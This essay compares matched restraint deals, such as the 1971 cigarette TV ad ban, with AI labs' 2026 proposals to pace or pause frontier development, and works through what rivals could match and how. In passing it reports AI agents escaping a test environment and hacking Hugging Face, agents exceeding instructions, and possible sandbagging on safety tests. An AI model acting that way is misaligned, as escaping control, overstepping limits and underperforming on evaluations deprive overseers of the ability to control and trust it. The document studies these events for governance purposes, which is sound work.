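The companies saved money at first. Their advertising spending fell by a fifth to a third from 1970 to 1971, depending on whether promotions such as free samples are counted. Broadcasting had taken well over half the budget and the fall was smaller than that, so a good part of the broadcasting money had already moved to magazines, newspapers and billboards. According to the Federal Trade Commission's figures, which include promotions, spending rose from about $360 million in 1970 to about $490 million in 1975, though nearly all of the increase was inflation.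 By 1980 it was about $1.2 billion, roughly 60% more than in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

Tullock's formula may explain why the money came back. The formula depends only on the ratio between the rivals' efforts, so if a ban pushes two equal rivals from television into a medium where each dollar persuades half as many people, each still spends 25 to compete for a prize of 100. They save money only if extra dollars lose their effect faster in the new medium than in the old one. The economist Shi Qi, in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013), attributes the fall and recovery partly to companies learning how well the remaining media worked.

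Profits seem to have risen anyway. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found in *Finessing the Political System* (1988) that the ban helped tobacco companies' share prices. E. Woodrow Eckard found in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that profit margins rose afterwards and competition for market share weakened. The ban also protected the established companies from newcomers, who could no longer use television to introduce a brand.

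The companies also benefited because most of the health messages disappeared. Once the cigarette ads were gone, stations no longer had to broadcast the messages for free. James Hamilton, in *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972), estimated that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the ads had increased it. Cigarette sales per adult fell from 1967 to 1970, then rose in each of the next three years. It is hard to say how much of the higher profit came from the companies no longer advertising against each other and how much from the loss of the health messages.

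### Counting ads and counting effort

| Arrangement | Who enforced it | What they could count | Where the effort went |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Pledge | The two candidates, with the press watching | The cost of broadcast and online ads | The candidates' own ads, plus some mail, phone calls and canvassing |
| Repledge (never opened) | A payment company would have | Dollars pledged | To charity, unless donors gave again elsewhere |
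| Cigarette ads | The federal government | Any ad on television or radio | Print, billboards, sponsorship and promotions |

The cigarette ad ban was the easiest to police because the permitted amount was zero. Anybody could see that an ad on the air was a breach, and nobody had to estimate what each company would have spent otherwise. Repledge needed that kind of estimate and had no way to get it. The People's Pledge fell in between, because it didn't need the estimate but did require the candidates to find out what each ad had cost and agree on whether it counted.

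A limit of zero is simple only if everyone agrees on what it covers. After the 1971 ban on television cigarette ads, R. J. Reynolds ran television ads for Winchester, a "little cigar" that looked much like a cigarette, until Congress extended the ban to little cigars in 1973. The company also began sponsoring stock-car racing's top series, which put the Winston cigarette name back on television without an ad.

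A cap on each side's total spending would leave fewer such routes open, but it is much harder to check. John Kerry and William Weld agreed to one in their 1996 Senate race, also in Massachusetts, and by the end of the campaign each had accused the other of breaking it.

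## What have AI companies said they will do if their rivals slow down?

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

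This was not a matched stand-down, because the other project would give up nothing. OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and it seems never to have found one that did.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. No laboratory paused. AI systems are now far more powerful than the original GPT-4, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out. Although the letter called for a joint pause, it gave no laboratory a way to make its own pause conditional on the others'.

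### Safeguards that last until a rival drops them

Some companies' safety policies allow them to do less on safety depending on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI may relax those requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and conclude that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

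Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is less specific. It says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a clause like OpenAI's. If a rival was about to build a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026, promising to delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay would last, at most, until it lost its lead.

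The clauses on relaxing safeguards are conditional pledges in reverse. States that join the National Popular Vote compact carry on as before until enough others have joined, whereas the AI companies start out restrained and a single developer can free them all, even if it never promised anything. Suppose three companies keep safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a newcomer releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, all three could lower their safeguards to just above 3.

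There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to break into computers, OpenAI would lose customers by holding back a similar model and might prevent little harm. The clause may also discourage cheating, since a rival that drops its safeguards to win customers gains less if OpenAI can do the same. But OpenAI decides whether its own conditions are met, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that they are.

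### A pause only if others stop too

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable of the day) to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The call came in *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay from Anthropic's research institute. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and each engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that humans might lose control of the result.

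Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026). It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. According to EM360Tech, the laboratories would also need to agree on when the pause would start and end and who would check. Anthropic accepted that one laboratory could pause immediately, but expected this to change little except which laboratory was ahead.

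These conditions resemble an assurance contract with no number set for the threshold. A group of "several" laboratories could leave out a strong competitor, and in the earlier contest between three equal rivals, the one that stayed out gained more than the two that cut their spending. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he was open to a pause if everyone joined. That condition would leave no rival outside the pause, but it would let any one developer block it. Anthropic's institute left the details to later research and to meetings with policymakers, researchers and civil society groups.

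On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

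The AI workers who signed the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause. The statement therefore did not say what would start a slowdown or who would decide when to start it, and nobody gave anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape its wording.

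Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, because any laboratory that slows alone risks falling behind. That description may be wrong if the signatories are as worried as they sound. Like the more fearful firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they would mainly need assurance that their rivals had stopped, and the tools the employees asked for would presumably include a way to check. A firm that fears disaster less would still want to keep going after its rivals had stopped.

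### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A week later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

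*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) sets out a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators could help show whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but a company can admit them without slowing its development of models. Amodei left the limits on speed to an agreement among the companies and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He did not say at what date or level of capability the limits would begin.

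Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making later ones safe. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

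Altman and Musk both backed the call, according to the headline of a report linked from Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026). Their support made an agreement seem more plausible, but backing a slowdown in general does not commit them to matching a particular one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have confirmed that they are in talks. Altman has also explained to his employees three proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

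The US government did not offer to set a common pace. In late September President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. On 29 September the White House published an Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such steps might make a later agreement easier to check, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves.

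### What the companies have actually stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed their own development twice since July 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | Why | When it would resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training, for two weeks | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | When OpenAI decided |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models | When Anthropic decided |
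| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Its agents went beyond their instructions | When OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

Neither company made its slowdown depend on the other's. OpenAI described its summer measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Anthropic disclosed its pause only at the start of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two pauses may have overlapped, which would have offset some of the competitive disadvantage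 of pausing, but OpenAI could hardly have counted on a pause that Anthropic had not announced.

Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the July statement but hoped that next time companies would act before an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic agreed that a lawful, verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing would be good for the world.

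OpenAI paused training again on the last weekend of September. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). In one case, the agents had posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed. This is a loose rule, but a rival could not plan around it because OpenAI pauses over whatever it finds alarming at the time.

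### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's November delay was the only one of the four that did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model, and to improve alignment, or how well a model behaves as its developers intend.

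*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work. Amodei also disclosed that the company had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters for detecting misuse. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

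*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay too. But Anthropic had already decided on its own delay, so its rivals had nothing to gain by agreeing. A conditional offer would have given them a reason to delay. For example, Anthropic could have offered to wait a further six weeks if OpenAI and Google DeepMind also delayed by six weeks.

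OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, rather than a delay. Laboratories would agree on the limits, and each would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

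OpenAI could reply that it had already done its share of slowing down. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and a commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks that OpenAI lost about as much time to safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic has now given up. If so, the two companies may be in roughly the same positions relative to each other as if neither had slowed down. But this happened by accident, and they could not rely on it happening again.

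Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay's effect using a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the model the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

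The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to each new AI model, whereas the training delay happens only once. If developers kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, according to the group's model. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The forecasters estimate that this would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They assumed that the law started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which they admit is generous.

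If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, Anthropic also gave up very little. With the illustrative numbers in Gan's model of the AI race, a company level with one rival has a 50% chance of winning. Falling six weeks behind would lower that to about 47%, and falling three days behind would lower it to 49.8%. A rival could match such a short delay and lose almost nothing, but neither delay would make the world much safer.

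It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done if it had not announced a pause. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public lie. Staff would know what the company had planned, which makes them better witnesses than a rival or a journalist. But they could expose only a clear deception, and a company's plans for its next model may never have been definite enough for anyone to say how much the announcement changed them.

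A law would solve some of these problems, at least among companies in the United States. If every American developer had to wait 60 days, none would have to trust the others to do the same, and a government agency would judge whether they had complied. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

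### Is asking for a slowdown good business?

Many people suspect that the companies are promoting themselves. Enderle, a technology analyst, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's June essay was more about strategic marketing than about reining in developers. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. According to Nolan, the summer pauses came as OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the November announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

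A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Established companies can afford evaluators and safety teams more easily than newcomers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the criticisms of the July statement, along with the complaint that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, makes the same point about Altman, somewhat sarcastically.

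The tobacco companies' offer to stop advertising on television is a useful comparison. The offer served their interests and protected them from new brands, but the advertisements did disappear. Companies can keep a promise that serves them, but their self-interest is a good reason to look at who else the promise would harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly responded by acknowledging that slowing down hurts them competitively (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead before. It's difficult to check how much, but moving more than 100 technical staff away from improving a company's main product is expensive.

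The companies argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks that rushing to build powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if it does the building, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake. But every company can believe this about itself. If two companies each expect 80% from their own project and 60% from the other's, both keep going, even if both think a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%.

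### The lead over China

Other critics think a slowdown among American companies would let China take the lead. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers share this fear because China's freely downloadable models are closing the gap. heise's *Skynet scenario* describes a similar worry in Anthropic's June essay, that less cautious developers could use a pause to catch up. Enderle doubts anyone could prevent this, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

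Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must keep their lead. But he thinks American companies can slow down without losing that lead. He would keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while the US government seeks a safety agreement with Beijing.

He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If China kept its present speed, an American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead and probably more. To get the full year or two, China would also have to slow down, either by choice or because of export controls.

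Lifland goes further, arguing that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He and his colleagues would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. They would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He and Lifland disagree partly about China, but also about safety research, because Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe.

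## What would two AI developers have to match, and on what terms?

Two American developers that wanted to slow down together would first have to agree on what each would give up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. While legislators can match votes one for one, AI developers could match computing power, training runs, months of delay or several other things, and the choice affects which developer ends up ahead.

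### Six units against four

Suppose developer A plans a training run that uses 6 units of computing power, and developer B plans one that uses 4. If each gives up 3 units, A has 3 left and B has 1, so A goes from having 1.5 times as much computing power as B to having three times as much. If each gives up half, A has 3 units and B has 2, so A still has 1.5 times as much.

Preserving the ratio doesn't necessarily preserve A's lead in time, which is what counts in Gan's model of the race. In that model, a company's stock of computing doubles every six months, and its research speed rises with the square root of the computing it uses. The table applies Gan's formula to A and B, treating the 6 and the 4 as the computing each puts into research at the start. Without a deal, A takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every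 field.

| Deal | Computing at the start | A arrives after | B arrives after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 4 | 18.0 months | 20.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Each gives up 3 units | 3 and 1 | 22.1 months | 29.4 months | 7.3 months |
| Each gives up half | 3 and 2 | 22.1 months | 24.7 months | 2.6 months |
| Both stop for four months, then resume | 6 and 4 | 19.5 months | 21.7 months | 2.2 months |

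Halving barely changes A's lead. Giving up equal amounts triples it, and with Gan's illustrative numbers A's chance of winning the market rises from 54% to 63%.

An equal stop also keeps the lead about the same, but four months without research delays A by only a month and a half, because new chips keep arriving and both companies resume with more computing power than before. Both would have to stop for about nine and a half months to delay A by four. A contract that promises "four months" therefore has to specify whether it means a four-month stop or a four-month delay in reaching some level of capability.

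### Computing power and training runs

More computing usually produces a more capable AI model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model which implies that if computing grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. It assumes that researchers need computing to discover better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, casts some doubt on how much these discoveries depend on computing. He estimated the computing needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models and concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, so a company under a cap could still learn to get more out of each chip.

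A developer could also move its computing to whatever the deal doesn't cover. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many laws are based on the assumption that developers improve AI by making pretraining bigger. Developers can also let a model reason for longer when someone uses it. Epoch AI adds in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that different kinds of training turn computing into capability at different rates. If A cuts a unit of pretraining and B cuts a unit of reasoning training, they may be giving up quite different amounts of capability.

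A company under a limit can also have other companies do some of its work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes barring companies under a limit from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

A company could get around a limit on the number of training runs by merging two runs into one, or by continuing to train an old model and calling the result an update. A limit on the size of runs avoids this problem, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that a fixed size threshold would catch more new models every year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch a steadier 14 to 16 a year, but the companies would have to tell each other the size of their largest runs.

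### Limiting the model's score

OpenAI's perplexity proposal would limit the model itself rather than what goes into it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI usually reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

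Two companies can't directly compare these scores. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models break text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a one-in-eight chance, for a perplexity of 8. Another splits the same word into three pieces and gives each a one-in-two chance, so the whole word still has a one-in-eight chance, but the model's perplexity is 2. Each company also measures its loss on its own private code. A third party could fix both problems with a shared test.

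Training after pretraining is harder to handle. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out on 4 December that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's own index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan warned that if a deal capped only pretraining, laboratories would put more into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous.

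A company could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so the score would make it appear very weak. Auditors would spot that trick, but probably not every subtler one. The three researchers still think the limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

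### Dates

Anyone can see when a company releases a model. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that developers agree on a minimum gap between major releases and lengthen it by two weeks at a time, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. No company would have to stop abruptly, and all of them could shorten the gap again if one cheated.

But a release date shows when a company starts selling a model, and by then it may have used the model in its own research for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can see each other's progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace. A deal to delay releases could make this worse by lengthening the time in which nobody outside sees the newest models.

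The time between the start of one model's training and the start of the next is closer to what matters, but research continues during that time, which is why the forecasters thought Anthropic's six-week delay would achieve so little.

### AI researchers, human researchers and money

Amodei's waiting period limits the use of new models in AI research. That use should track the pace of progress better as AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It notes that people who doubt AI will speed up its own development have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to do little to slow research. A company could get round the rule by describing research as testing or safety work, or by running new models on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation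 Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that don't mention computing power need an account of how companies use it.

Two companies could instead freeze hiring. Head counts are easy to understand, but contractors can replace employees, and one excellent researcher may matter more than ten average ones. AI agents make head count an even weaker measure, since by June Claude was already writing most of the code added to Anthropic's systems.

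Capital spending is visible in a listed company's accounts, but a company can rent computing power instead of buying it, and the same data centre can serve customers or train models. Models also arrive long after the money is spent, so a matched cut in construction would have little effect on those due next year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that this delay will grow as projects get larger.

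### The run that was never going to start

Whatever the unit, a company can offer to cancel something it never intended to do. If A planned a run of 6 units of computing but claims it planned 12, it can "halve" the run without giving anything up. If B then honestly halves its own run from 4 units to 2, A has three times as much computing as B.

As with Anthropic's six-week delay, outsiders can hardly tell what A would otherwise have done. Using past records as the baseline would help, but a company that expected a deal could increase its research beforehand to have more to give up.

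If all companies accept the same ceiling, nobody has to establish what each had planned. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company publish how it uses its computing, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that no company use more than a fixed share, for example 15%, to improve capabilities.

A ceiling like this can still upset the balance between rivals. Suppose A's 6 units for research come out of a total of 10, and B's 4 come out of a total of 16 because B has many more customers. Under a 15% ceiling, A can use 1.5 units for research and B can use 2.4. B was behind and is now ahead, so A would be foolish to sign. They could set a different percentage for each company, but then they would be bargaining over baselines again.

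### Coordinated pausing

Developers could also agree to stop when something particular happens. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme of this kind in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and publishes no related research.
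3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
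|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

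They consider the voluntary version the weakest. Under a contract alone, a company could decide to pay the penalty and carry on. They want a legal requirement eventually, but until then they favour the mutual auditor as a good compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept.

The scheme has no baseline problem in the usual sense, because developers stop whatever they are doing with the models it covers. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as "similar". If B is a generation behind A, B may have no similar model and can catch up while A is paused. Alaga and Schuett also worry that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, and that a trailing company might want a pause so that it can catch up.

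The companies' own pauses in 2026 reached only the second step. When OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack, the full scheme would presumably have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stop work on similar models too.

Later work has developed parts of the scheme but has not put it into effect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines the scheme's legal risks, which are greater when developers agree to pause than when each decides alone. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could do some of a mutual auditor's job, but they can't tell Anthropic's rivals to stop.

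### Four ways to pace one country

The AI Futures Project's August proposals rely mostly on the US government, so that no company has to trust another. The simplest is a temporary halt in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could set up the halt quickly, though they might use the time to generate training data for later.

A second option would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

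In Gan's scenario, if companies keep racing, making each one use 25% of its computing for safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on capability research cuts it to 4%. If these numbers are anywhere near right, the limit on research is the more important half of the rule.

The nine-month wait before using models in AI research is an alternative to fixed shares of computing. It would slow progress less at first and more later, when AI is more capable and, in the project's view, extra time is worth more.

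The last option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps averaging 1% a month. A company that made its work safer could then move faster. In August the project thought this was the best system in principle, though it warned that companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. By December it preferred limits on research computing for the time being, as Lifland explains in his reply to Amodei.

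Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the period of runaway AI progress by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

### A pledge by the researchers

Under a proposal posted online in May 2026, individual researchers would make the pledge instead of their companies. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N researchers at each leading laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first gauge what terms researchers might accept, and a website would then show how many had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories.

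This is a threshold pledge, so nobody would have to walk out alone. But if each company loses the same number of people, the one with fewer researchers sacrifices more. If N is 100, a company with 500 capability researchers loses a fifth of them, while one with 2,000 loses a twentieth.

The personal risks are considerable. A company could dismiss researchers who walked out against its wishes. Those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor, and about two-thirds of the country's top AI researchers were educated abroad. Chinese researchers might attract their government's attention. The site would also have to confirm that each signatory worked at a laboratory, and the proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leak would give employers a list of staff prepared to walk out.

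A reader guessed that less cautious laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, and argued that a year-long stoppage would therefore also need staff from companies such as xAI. The proposal does require signatures from those companies' staff, but that gives the laboratory with the fewest worried researchers a veto over everyone else's walkout.

The same reader wondered whether progress might depend more on computing and data than on researchers. The author thought laboratories still needed their people but agreed that those people might be running out of time to make a big difference. Even if the pledge never took effect, the number of signatures would be informative, because signing it would be riskier than signing July's open letter was.

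### Staff who own shares

Researchers who own shares in their employer have another reason to dislike a pause. Suppose one of them holds $2 million in shares and a pause by her company alone would cut the share price by 20%. She would lose $400,000, and a rival that is still training models might offer her a better deal. If she accepted, she would take her knowledge with her, so the company that paused could lose expertise as well as time.

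If the rival pauses too, it has less reason to hire her, and her own company's shares may not fall as far because the company isn't falling behind. Alaga and Schuett make a similar argument about investors, who would have few better places to put their money if all the leading developers paused together. A company outside the agreement could still hire her, even if the members agreed not to recruit each other's staff.

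Share ownership also makes staff less reliable witnesses. An engineer who discovers that her company is secretly breaking the deal might lose much of her savings by reporting it. A contract could offset this with a reward for accurate reports, and companies could pay bonuses to people who stay through the pause.

### What the contract has to fix

**Trigger.** A calendar date is the easiest trigger to agree on. A safety test that finds dangerous skills is a better sign that a pause is needed, but a company that would then have to stop has a reason to train its model to do badly on such tests. The contract would therefore need someone outside the company to choose and run them.

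**Duration.** *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on deals between countries, points out that computing keeps growing during a pause, even if everyone respects it. The later a cheat starts, the less time it can therefore take to overtake the others. On Gan's assumptions, over a year's pause a company's computing quadruples and its potential research speed doubles. Inspections every six months might be frequent enough at the start of the year but not by the end.

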